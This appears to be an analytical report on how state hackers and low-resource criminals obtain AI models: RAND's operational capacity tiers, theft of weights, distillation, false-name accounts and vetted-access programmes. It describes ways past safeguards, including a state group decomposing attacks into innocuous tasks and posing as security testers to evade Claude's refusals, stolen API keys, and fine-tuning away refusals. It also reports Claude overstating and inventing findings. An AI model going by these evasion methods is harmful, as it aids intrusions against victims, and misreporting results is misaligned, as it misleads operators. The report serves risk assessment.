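# Differences in Model Access Between State Hackers and Low-Resource Criminals

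## Attackers, their resources and the ways to reach a model

Attackers use AI models to write malicious code, search software for flaws, draft deceptive emails and, increasingly, carry out whole stages of a break-in. Developers and governments test new models to estimate how much damage attackers could do with them. Every test depends on assumptions about the attacker, because attackers differ in which models they can get and what they have the resources to do with them.

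An intelligence service and a lone extortionist may both want an AI that will help them break into the same company. The service can train its own model, steal one, or ask a friendly developer for a version that refuses nothing. The extortionist, with a laptop and perhaps a few hundred dollars, can download a free model, pay for a commercial chatbot that often refuses criminal requests, or buy whatever a seller on an underground forum claims to offer. The two will probably end up with different models. Which version of a model a risk assessment should test depends on how different those models are and how much the difference matters to the company under attack.

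A state actor is a government agency that conducts cyber operations, such as an intelligence service, or a group that does so for one. A low-resource criminal is an individual or small group, such as an extortionist, that attacks for gain with little money, skill or infrastructure.

In practice, well-funded state hackers sometimes use the same models as everyone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, several suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters and a single French-speaking political activist all used Anthropic's ordinary commercial Claude models, some of them through access keys stolen from paying customers. But Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, where an agency running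 a private model on its own machines would leave no trace. The cases therefore don't show what else such agencies have.

### Weights, closed and open models, and safeguards

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and anyone who has the file has most of what the developer paid for in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a study from the American research organisation RAND, makes this point. To run the model, someone with the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. An attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

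The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through interfaces the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models.

Safeguards are a developer's measures against misuse. Developers use several layers of them because each one sometimes fails. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that scan what users send and what the model returns, and block what looks dangerous. Developers also monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests and can ban the accounts responsible. A jailbreak is an input that gets forbidden help from a model despite these safeguards. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the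 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The production model is the model as ordinary customers get it, with every safeguard switched on.

Most of these layers stop working once the weights are public. A user who runs the model at home can leave out the classifier, and the developer receives no requests to monitor and has no account to ban. Refusal training remains because it is part of the weights, but it offers little protection against a determined user. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such users can remove it by fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of their own choosing, and can add harmful abilities in the same way. The developer can update the filters on a closed model or shut the service down,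 but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

### Measuring what a model adds

Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the model than with what was already available, such as search engines, existing hacking tools and older models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between several forms of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to take on bigger and better-defended victims.

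The kind of AI help that matters most depends on who is attacking. *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page matrix from the security company Irregular, matches attackers' levels of expertise to the kinds of help an AI could give them. For a technical person with no security background, the worrying gain is the ability to run an attack from start to finish. A specialised criminal group can already do that, but would gain access to hardened targets and the ability to run targeted phishing on a larger scale. For a nation-state, the matrix lists entirely new methods of attack and the ability to run far more operations at once. A test that measures only whether a model helps someone run an attack from start to finish would therefore miss most of what a state might want from it.

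Testers use tasks of different sizes. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must solve a security puzzle, such as by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable program, and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Murray and colleagues rely partly on Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team took. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where attackers have to chain many steps together, moving from machine to machine as they would in a real company's network.

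Scores on either depend on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or training. A model that fails a task five times may solve it once in a hundred tries. Zhang points out that whether five or a hundred tries is the fairer test depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has.

### RAND's five operational capacity tiers

Developers' safety policies share no common scale for comparing attackers by resources, since some describe the attacker in detail and others leave the attacker out. RAND offered a scale of five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full. Each category has a rough upper limit and includes any operation less capable than, or comparable to, one with the people, time and money listed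 in the table.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
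| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major existing attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state help such as legal cover and interception | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
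| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Petty criminals belong at OC1 and OC2. Established ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, belong at OC3, where Murray and colleagues put both of their ransomware scenarios. States make up OC4 and OC5. The budget ceiling for an OC4 operation is a thousand times that for OC2, and the real gap is wider because states can often reuse tools they have already paid for, while a criminal who needs a new tool has to buy or build it for the job. RAND observes that one more attack costs a state far less than the full price of developing the capability. By RAND's definition, the top countries can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

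RAND defined the tiers to work out how well an AI company must protect its weights from thieves of varying ability, and the definitions don't cover which AI the thief uses. Applying the tiers to attackers who use AI against other victims extends them beyond that purpose, as Murray and colleagues did when they placed phishing at OC1 and espionage at OC5. The tiers classify operations, but a risk assessment usually starts from a type of attacker, and an intelligence agency can also run a low-budget, careless campaign. Murray and colleagues therefore treated an "OC3 actor" as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. An actor tier in this sense is a class of attackers defined by skill, staff, money, time and infrastructure.

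A single scale also combines attributes that can vary independently. A gang may have money but no skill, for example. Zhang therefore proposes rating six attributes separately: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The types of attacker also overlap. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that some criminal organisations include state hackers working on the side. RAND itself treats the categories as thresholds on a continuum, which seems right.

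AI also complicates the headcounts. According to Anthropic, the activist, the criminals and the Russian group each sustained campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. If one person with a good model can do the work of ten, that person's operation might count as OC3 on an OC1 budget. When studying which models attackers can reach, it is safer to assign tiers by the resources they have before using AI. Otherwise the tier already includes the model's help, and there is no baseline for measuring uplift.

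### The ladder of access

Zhang describes access as a spectrum, from systems a company keeps for internal use to full public release of weights, data and code. To an attacker, access looks more like a series of levels, each of which gives more control over the model and most of which require something extra.

A public chatbot gives the least access. Signing up takes little more than an email address, all the developer's safeguards apply, and the user types requests one at a time. An application programming interface, or API, gives more access by letting a customer's software send requests directly to the model. The customer pays by volume and can connect the model to hacking tools or run several copies in parallel. The safeguards usually remain, but the model can work through a long attack without a person typing each request.

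The third level of access is a vetted-user programme, in which the developer checks who the customer is and then offers a more capable model or looser restrictions. Zhang cites the example of Anthropic, which kept its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns and arranged restricted access instead. An extortionist is unlikely to get in by applying honestly, which leaves deceit or theft. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

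Attackers on the fourth rung run downloaded weights. They can do this without permission, but they need bought or rented hardware and some skill in setting it up. An attacker who steals a closed model's weights is also on this rung, but with a better model than the public can download.

The top level is a model the attacker has trained. The attacker decides what it learns, including whether it learns to refuse requests. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023. Even the smaller sum is almost eight times the whole budget of an OC4 operation and far more than any criminal at OC1 or OC2 could afford. A state could still justify the cost because it would pay for the model once and use it in hundreds of operations.

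How much the higher levels of access are worth depends on how far capability has spread. Lohn sets out three possible situations: a few organisations restrict access to the best systems, providers sell widely but struggle to control what customers do, or capable models spread until restriction hardly works. In 2026 all three exist. Mythos began under restricted access, thieves and spies used commercial Claude accounts, and open-weight models were free to download.

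### Which model, which safeguards, how much computing

A higher level of access does not always give an attacker a better model. A model that is free to download may be less capable than the closed chatbot three levels below it. This is because "access" covers three separate things: which model the attacker has, which safeguards are still in force, and how much computing power the attacker can use to run it.

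The model, its safeguards and the computing it runs on can change independently. A successful jailbreak removes a safeguard but leaves the model as it was. So does a helpful-only model, a variant that a developer trains to follow instructions without training it to refuse. A stolen API key gives the thief the same commercial model with the same filters, but the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name. Anthropic reports that the activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. One criminal group sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

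Computing is the easiest of the three to overlook. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, an OC1 attacker's $1,000 would buy about 200 million tokens. An OC4 operation could afford ten thousand times as many, and could use them for repeated attempts, many targets at once or a months-long search for flaws.

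However, Lohn argues that a cheap, weaker model may do better where volume decides the outcome, and that the best model adds nothing to a task simple enough for an inferior one. Lacking an intelligence service's resources may matter very little to an extortionist sending fake invoices, but a great deal to someone trying to get into a well-defended network.

Risk estimates often ignore these distinctions. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has complete access to a system's dangerous capabilities, whether by getting around the safeguards of a closed model or by modifying an open-weight one. On that assumption, they estimated that the AI of 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of nine attack scenarios but did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The figures come from estimates by human experts and by language models acting as experts, and the researchers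 advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For comparing states with petty criminals, the assumption is a bigger problem than the uncertainty, because it treats both as having the same AI. To drop it, an assessor has to specify the model variant, the safeguards left on, the tools, the budget and the human help separately for each actor tier.

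## How states train, steal, modify or borrow models

An intelligence agency has several ways to get a model that will help it break into networks. It can train one or have a domestic company do so. It can also steal a developer's weights, adapt an open-weight model, train a model on the answers of a rival's model, or open accounts with a foreign company under false names. An agency on good terms with a developer can buy a less restricted version of its model under contract. These methods differ widely in cost and secrecy, and many states can't use all of them.

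### Training a model at home

A state has the most control over a model it trains itself. The state agency, or a company working for it, chooses the training data, decides whether the model learns to refuse any requests, and keeps all records of its use in-house.

Training a leading model from scratch is the most expensive route. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. It puts training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars and expects single runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. The hardware costs even more. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, a normal size for frontier work in 2026, takes $3 billion to $5 billion of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A government would also need the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how,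 which Woodward and Rogoyski say money alone does not buy.

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models.

Neither government has to train models itself, because both have companies that do. The US government has shown that it can restrict access to a company's models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers abroad got Fable back on 1 July. An executive order, also issued in June, set up a standing government review of frontier models before release. The June measures let the government inspect and withhold models, but did not go as far as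 compelling a company to build one for hacking.

Building an older model is much cheaper. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost single-digit millions to reproduce in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. Building one for hacking seems a poor use of money, though, when anyone can download a newer model for free.

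### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model avoids the cost of training one. The thief gets the developer's model and can remove its safeguards as easily as those of a downloaded model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that an adversary could also distribute the unrestricted version at scale.

The thief still has to run the model, which requires its architecture and a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A closed model of similar size would need about as much. The thief also needs software that splits the model across the chips, and engineers who can write it or adapt the developer's own. None of this would stop a capable state. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure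 for running open-weight or licensed models on sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a single hacking unit would need only a small part of that infrastructure.

A stolen model also becomes outdated, because its developer trains newer ones while the thief has to improve a snapshot without the people who made it. An agency might therefore try to steal the developer's methods as well as the weights. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress, describes them as far harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

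For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. By the experts' combined scores, eight were probably out of reach for anyone up to OC3 but feasible for states at OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed fairly well on what weaker attackers could do, but much less on what states could do.

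RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five attacker tiers. A developer at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations that leading state hackers run, but needs SL5 to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND warned that adequate protection would require immediate investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

Two years later, the industry was still planning for that level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of what it would involve in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work for a non-profit task force, and they credit OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer among the contributors. They aim to give AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

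The draft proposes keeping the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections and physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Larger models would then take longer to steal. At one megabyte per second, 2.8 terabytes would take about a month to get out. But some of what the design needs is missing. For example, makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. These gaps suggest that when the draft appeared in March 2026, no leading developer could count on stopping a top-priority state operation.

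No state is known to have carried out such a theft. RAND cites one case, arguably two, of a leading model of its day leaking irreversibly. Those models, from Meta and Mistral, leaked online, and RAND does not attribute either leak to a state. But national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

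### Adding secret data to an open model

An agency can also start from a free open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that fine-tuning one for a country's own language or priorities costs single-digit millions of dollars, which is within the budget of one OC4 operation. The agency can add data that nobody else has: software flaws it has found and kept secret, exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) it knows work, and logs of past break-ins.

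One group in Anthropic's September 2026 report quickly built up material of this kind. The operators were Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. They had Claude take apart the software of network appliances, guess at flaws, write attack code and test it on copies in their own lab, repeating this until something worked. In one month, a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage but doesn't name a government behind it. An agency doing the same work could train its own model on the records, which are convenient for training because each attempt ends in a test that passes or fails.

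The main weakness of this route is the underlying model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent at developing exploits, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading US models with their external safeguards off. The US models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

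Private data might close some of that gap. It would probably help more with narrow jobs, such as attacking one manufacturer's firewalls, than with the long chains of reasoning that a hard browser exploit requires. An agency that builds on a downloaded foreign model also can't be sure what its makers put in it.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Toner (2026), testifying to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, said that major AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones. The practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model without permission. The company sends the model a large number of questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to respond in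 the same way. This requires accounts, a base model and training hardware, but not access to the teacher's weights.

Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, over 3,500 fraudulent accounts produced nearly three million exchanges a day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba turned the transcripts into training data. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

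It is less clear how far these are state operations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government" awareness. Government awareness of a campaign does not show that the government ordered it. The Chinese embassy had already rejected a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

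For hacking, where the copied ability goes next matters more. Just Security argues that the US government has an interest of its own in keeping such abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. That would be hard because Moonshot and DeepSeek, two of the accused companies, publish their models' weights, so an agency in any country can benefit from the distillation without taking part in it.

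Sources differ on how much hacking skill distillation transfers. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous cyber tasks even when the harvested exchanges contain little on the subject, because general reasoning carries over. The teacher's safeguards are not transferred. The Decoder suggests that the transfer of hacking skill is limited because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the answers that would teach those skills rarely end up in the training data. That could explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse on exploits than on general tests, though a shortage of computing power for training might also explain it.

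Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, provides better evidence of a limit to distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers built hacking puzzles from public records of software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions, but Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. The researchers then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. Anthropic has an interest in showing both that distillation is dangerous and that its own defences work, but the two claims are compatible. Distillation probably spreads general ability faster than the hardest exploit skills, and a state with its own stock of exploits is better placed than most to supply those missing skills.

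### Using foreign services under false names

To borrow a model, an agency needs only an account. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. Proxy services, some known as "transfer stations", get around this by creating thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. The agency gets the production model, but the developer monitors its use and may ban the account.

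Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what skilled operators can do with such an account. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and identifies as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. This pretence was enough to get past its refusal training.

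People chose the targets, roughly thirty organisations including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, from the first scan to exploring the victim's internal systems, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At its busiest, the framework sent several requests a second.

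A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools and focused its own engineering on connecting them to the model. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity, and over the following ten days the company banned the accounts it identified.

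The Russian case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved more custom tooling. Anthropic calls the actor GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The actor's AI agents watched for signs that security products had detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instruction files for these workflows.

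Anthropic found that the actor targeted more than twenty organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The actor tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to deliver malware to guests, exported private WhatsApp conversations, and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for all of this. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos.

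### What the detected campaigns say about private models

These cases support an argument against treating states as a separate problem. If Chinese and Russian spies use Claude, they may have nothing better, in which case a test of the production model would cover them as well as everyone else.

The objection has some force. An agency that works through Claude exposes its targets, its methods and some of what it steals to an American company, which can cut off its access mid-operation. A team with an equally good private model would have strong reason to use that instead. The campaigns therefore suggest that these particular teams had nothing clearly better available for these jobs.

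They reveal much less about the rest of the state, because Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, as it acknowledges in the GTG-1002 report. Different teams within one government may also have different tools. GTG-1002 used public hacking software even though the Chinese state surely has better tools, and it may have used a commercial model for the same reasons, because it was adequate for the job and little would be lost if someone discovered it.

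Investigators can't fill the gap with evidence from victims either. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its stock of malware. The security company Bitdefender described seven families of the group's remote access tools. But code recovered from a victim's computer does not usually reveal which model helped to write it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that AI-written code hides the personal habits that help analysts recognise a programmer, so the group behind an attack also becomes harder to identify.

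Some government users did not know which model they were using. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person under surveillance. DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone who handled data for a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry, and in doing so exposed working passwords for a government database. Though neither case was a hacking operation, both suggest that people doing sensitive government work often use ordinary commercial products. They also give any agency with secrets a strong reason to run its models on its own hardware.

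The detected campaigns are best read as the minimum access states can get. A competent state team can at least use the production model and extract whatever it can from it through patience and deception.

### States with strong hackers and no frontier developer

Above that minimum, states differ greatly. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish "producer states", in practice the United States and China, from "dependent states", which are all the others, though some are more dependent than others. An American agency could in principle use any of the routes, and the strongest developers are in its own country. A Chinese agency has capable domestic companies, but their best models are worse at hacking than the American ones, and the companies have trouble getting enough chips.

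The US has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, later extended the restrictions to other places from which chips might be diverted. The controls may not be fully effective. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. Where the controls work, they slow the training of new Chinese models, but Chinese agencies keep the models they already have.

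Russia has some of the world's most experienced state hackers but none of the fifty top-ranked models. The operator that Anthropic linked to Midnight Blizzard depended on an American model. The defence-related user depended on a Chinese service that secretly passed requests to the company behind that model.

North Korea is further from training its own models. RAND cites a 2015 allegation that the country spends around $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. If that is still roughly right, one frontier training programme could use up the whole budget, even before the cost of a cluster to run it on. North Korean operators borrow models instead. CSIS describes a scheme in which they use ChatGPT, Gemini and other tools to win remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities, then use coding assistants to hold three or four of those jobs at once. Microsoft has also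 seen North Korean hackers use language models to study published software flaws and profile valuable targets.

These uses are modest, but they may matter a great deal to a country like North Korea. The security company CrowdStrike, which CSIS quotes, expects moderately resourced attackers such as North Korea to benefit most from AI. They have the skill to check and use a model's output, but until now they have lacked the staff to match the speed and scale of the leading powers. By comparison, CSIS sees Russian and Chinese espionage groups as mainly refining what they could already do.

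Less public evidence exists on Iran's models. Iran is in a similar position in that it has no frontier developer and no legitimate access to Claude, and long-standing US sanctions keep it from openly buying advanced chips. Its most likely sources are downloaded models and accounts under false names.

Dependence on foreign models hurts a country's defenders more than its hackers. When Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A hacking unit with stolen or false accounts would also have lost those two models, but it could have kept using others. Woodward and Rogoyski note that restrictions based on nationality are hard to enforce on individual accounts, and no government can switch off weights that a unit has already downloaded.

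Theft could improve such a state's access to models more than any other route, because it depends on skilled hackers, the one resource that North Korea and Iran have in quantity. Training a frontier model takes something like 100,000 chips, while running a copy might take a few dozen. Export controls can realistically keep a sanctioned country from acquiring 100,000 chips, but they are much less likely to keep it from acquiring a few dozen. A dependent state that stole a frontier model could therefore probably get the chips to run it.

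## Models supplied to governments and vetted users with fewer restrictions

A state on good terms with a frontier developer can ask for a model with fewer restrictions instead of stealing one or using false accounts. Security companies and other customers can ask too, if the developer is willing to vet them. The developer can lift different restrictions for different users, so their access may vary.

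### Changing the policy, the model or the filters

A usage policy is part of the contract and sets out what a customer may do with a model. If the developer relaxes only the policy, the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. To change that, the developer has to train a version that refuses less. Without changing the model, the developer can also switch off the classifiers that filter requests and answers.

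OpenAI has published figures that separate the effect of training from the effect of filters. In August 2026 it split Daybreak, its programme for approved security work, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the external cyber filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had built on Sol and trained to refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced hacking requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its filters on and 2.0 per cent with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent.

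Nearly all the refusals on these requests therefore came from Sol's training rather than its filters. OpenAI wrote the test to measure reduced refusals on high-risk work, so the filters probably matter more for everyday defensive work such as analysing malware. But testing Sol on these high-risk requests with only its filters off would have revealed very little about its hacking skill.

Fewer refusals don't make a model more skilled, either. OpenAI also tested how well the models could turn flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into full exploits. Under the standard step limit, Sol with its filters off did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol evidently didn't refuse those tasks, which suggests that its refusals depend heavily on how a request is phrased.

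Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic puts Fable on general sale with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas, but supplies Mythos only to vetted organisations.

### Government versions

Anthropic announced a set of models for US national security agencies in June 2025. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the models refuse less when handling classified information and that only people working in classified environments can use them. Anthropic also improved the models' understanding of defence material, important languages and cybersecurity data, and put them through the same safety testing as its other models.

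A person familiar with Anthropic's Claude Gov models told Nextgov/FCW that they can run in top-secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025). Anthropic says the data company Palantir has also built Claude into defence work on classified networks.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion, reports that Anthropic also loosened its usage policy for national security work. Customers still could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

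None of this shows that an American agency has a version of Claude that will break into networks on request. Anthropic announced fewer refusals on classified material and better analysis of cybersecurity data, neither of which is help with hacking. If an agency did use Claude that way, the public would probably not find out. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so Anthropic presumably can't monitor use there as it does on commercial accounts, and it would depend on the agency for any records.

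The Pentagon also signed agreements with OpenAI and Google in mid-2025. OpenAI has an application form for governments that want to join Daybreak. Agencies that join work under OpenAI's monitoring and may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, which makes Daybreak a poor tool for espionage. Some agencies also see models early. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with government agencies to test its then-unreleased Astra model. Testing shows agencies what a model can do, but doesn't by itself let them use it in operations.

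### Programmes for vetted defenders

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. The first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June Anthropic added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if an attacker got into it. For most of them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

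In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to a wider group through its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. The table lists them alongside OpenAI's two tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the developer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including bug hunters and open-source maintainers | Fewer blocks on malware analysis and on checking whether a flaw is real |
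| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Fewer blocks on authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Fewer blocks on authorised attacks against systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reduced refusals on some general-purpose models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Reduced refusals on more models, plus models trained for hacking work |

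Applicants must prove their identity, and the higher tiers require more evidence. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires government photo identification from individuals, and sometimes a live selfie. A firm that tests clients' defences needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a security flaw. Without that, it can show that it has a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

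A petty criminal would struggle to meet the Red Team requirements, but an intelligence service with a year to prepare could probably set up a front company that met them. However, an American developer would then be able to see what the service did with the model.

Usage policies still apply in both programmes. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline and any request with stated malicious intent in every tier. It keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default, and people can review what its automated monitoring flags. Some customers are exempt. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, with automated monitoring still running. Approval for Daybreak does not exempt users from data retention.

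OpenAI has tightened access as its models have improved. It gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which came before GPT-5.6-Cyber, Claw Times reported. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's August test, and security researchers complained that it still refused too much. OpenAI plans to remove it from the API in February 2027.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers in November 2026. These customers need separate approval, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) describes further identity checks and closer monitoring. OpenAI restricted Astra more than it had planned. In September, it promised in *Path to Astra* (2026) to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers and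 then to Daybreak Blue customers. By late November, Blue customers still got Astra with standard safeguards unless their organisation also had approval for Red.

The barrier for criminals is vetting, since price does little to keep them out. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so an attacker with $1,000 could buy 25 million.

### Does vetted access help defenders more than attackers?

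Developers offer these programmes so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers eventually get equally good models. Ordinary safeguards hinder this work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

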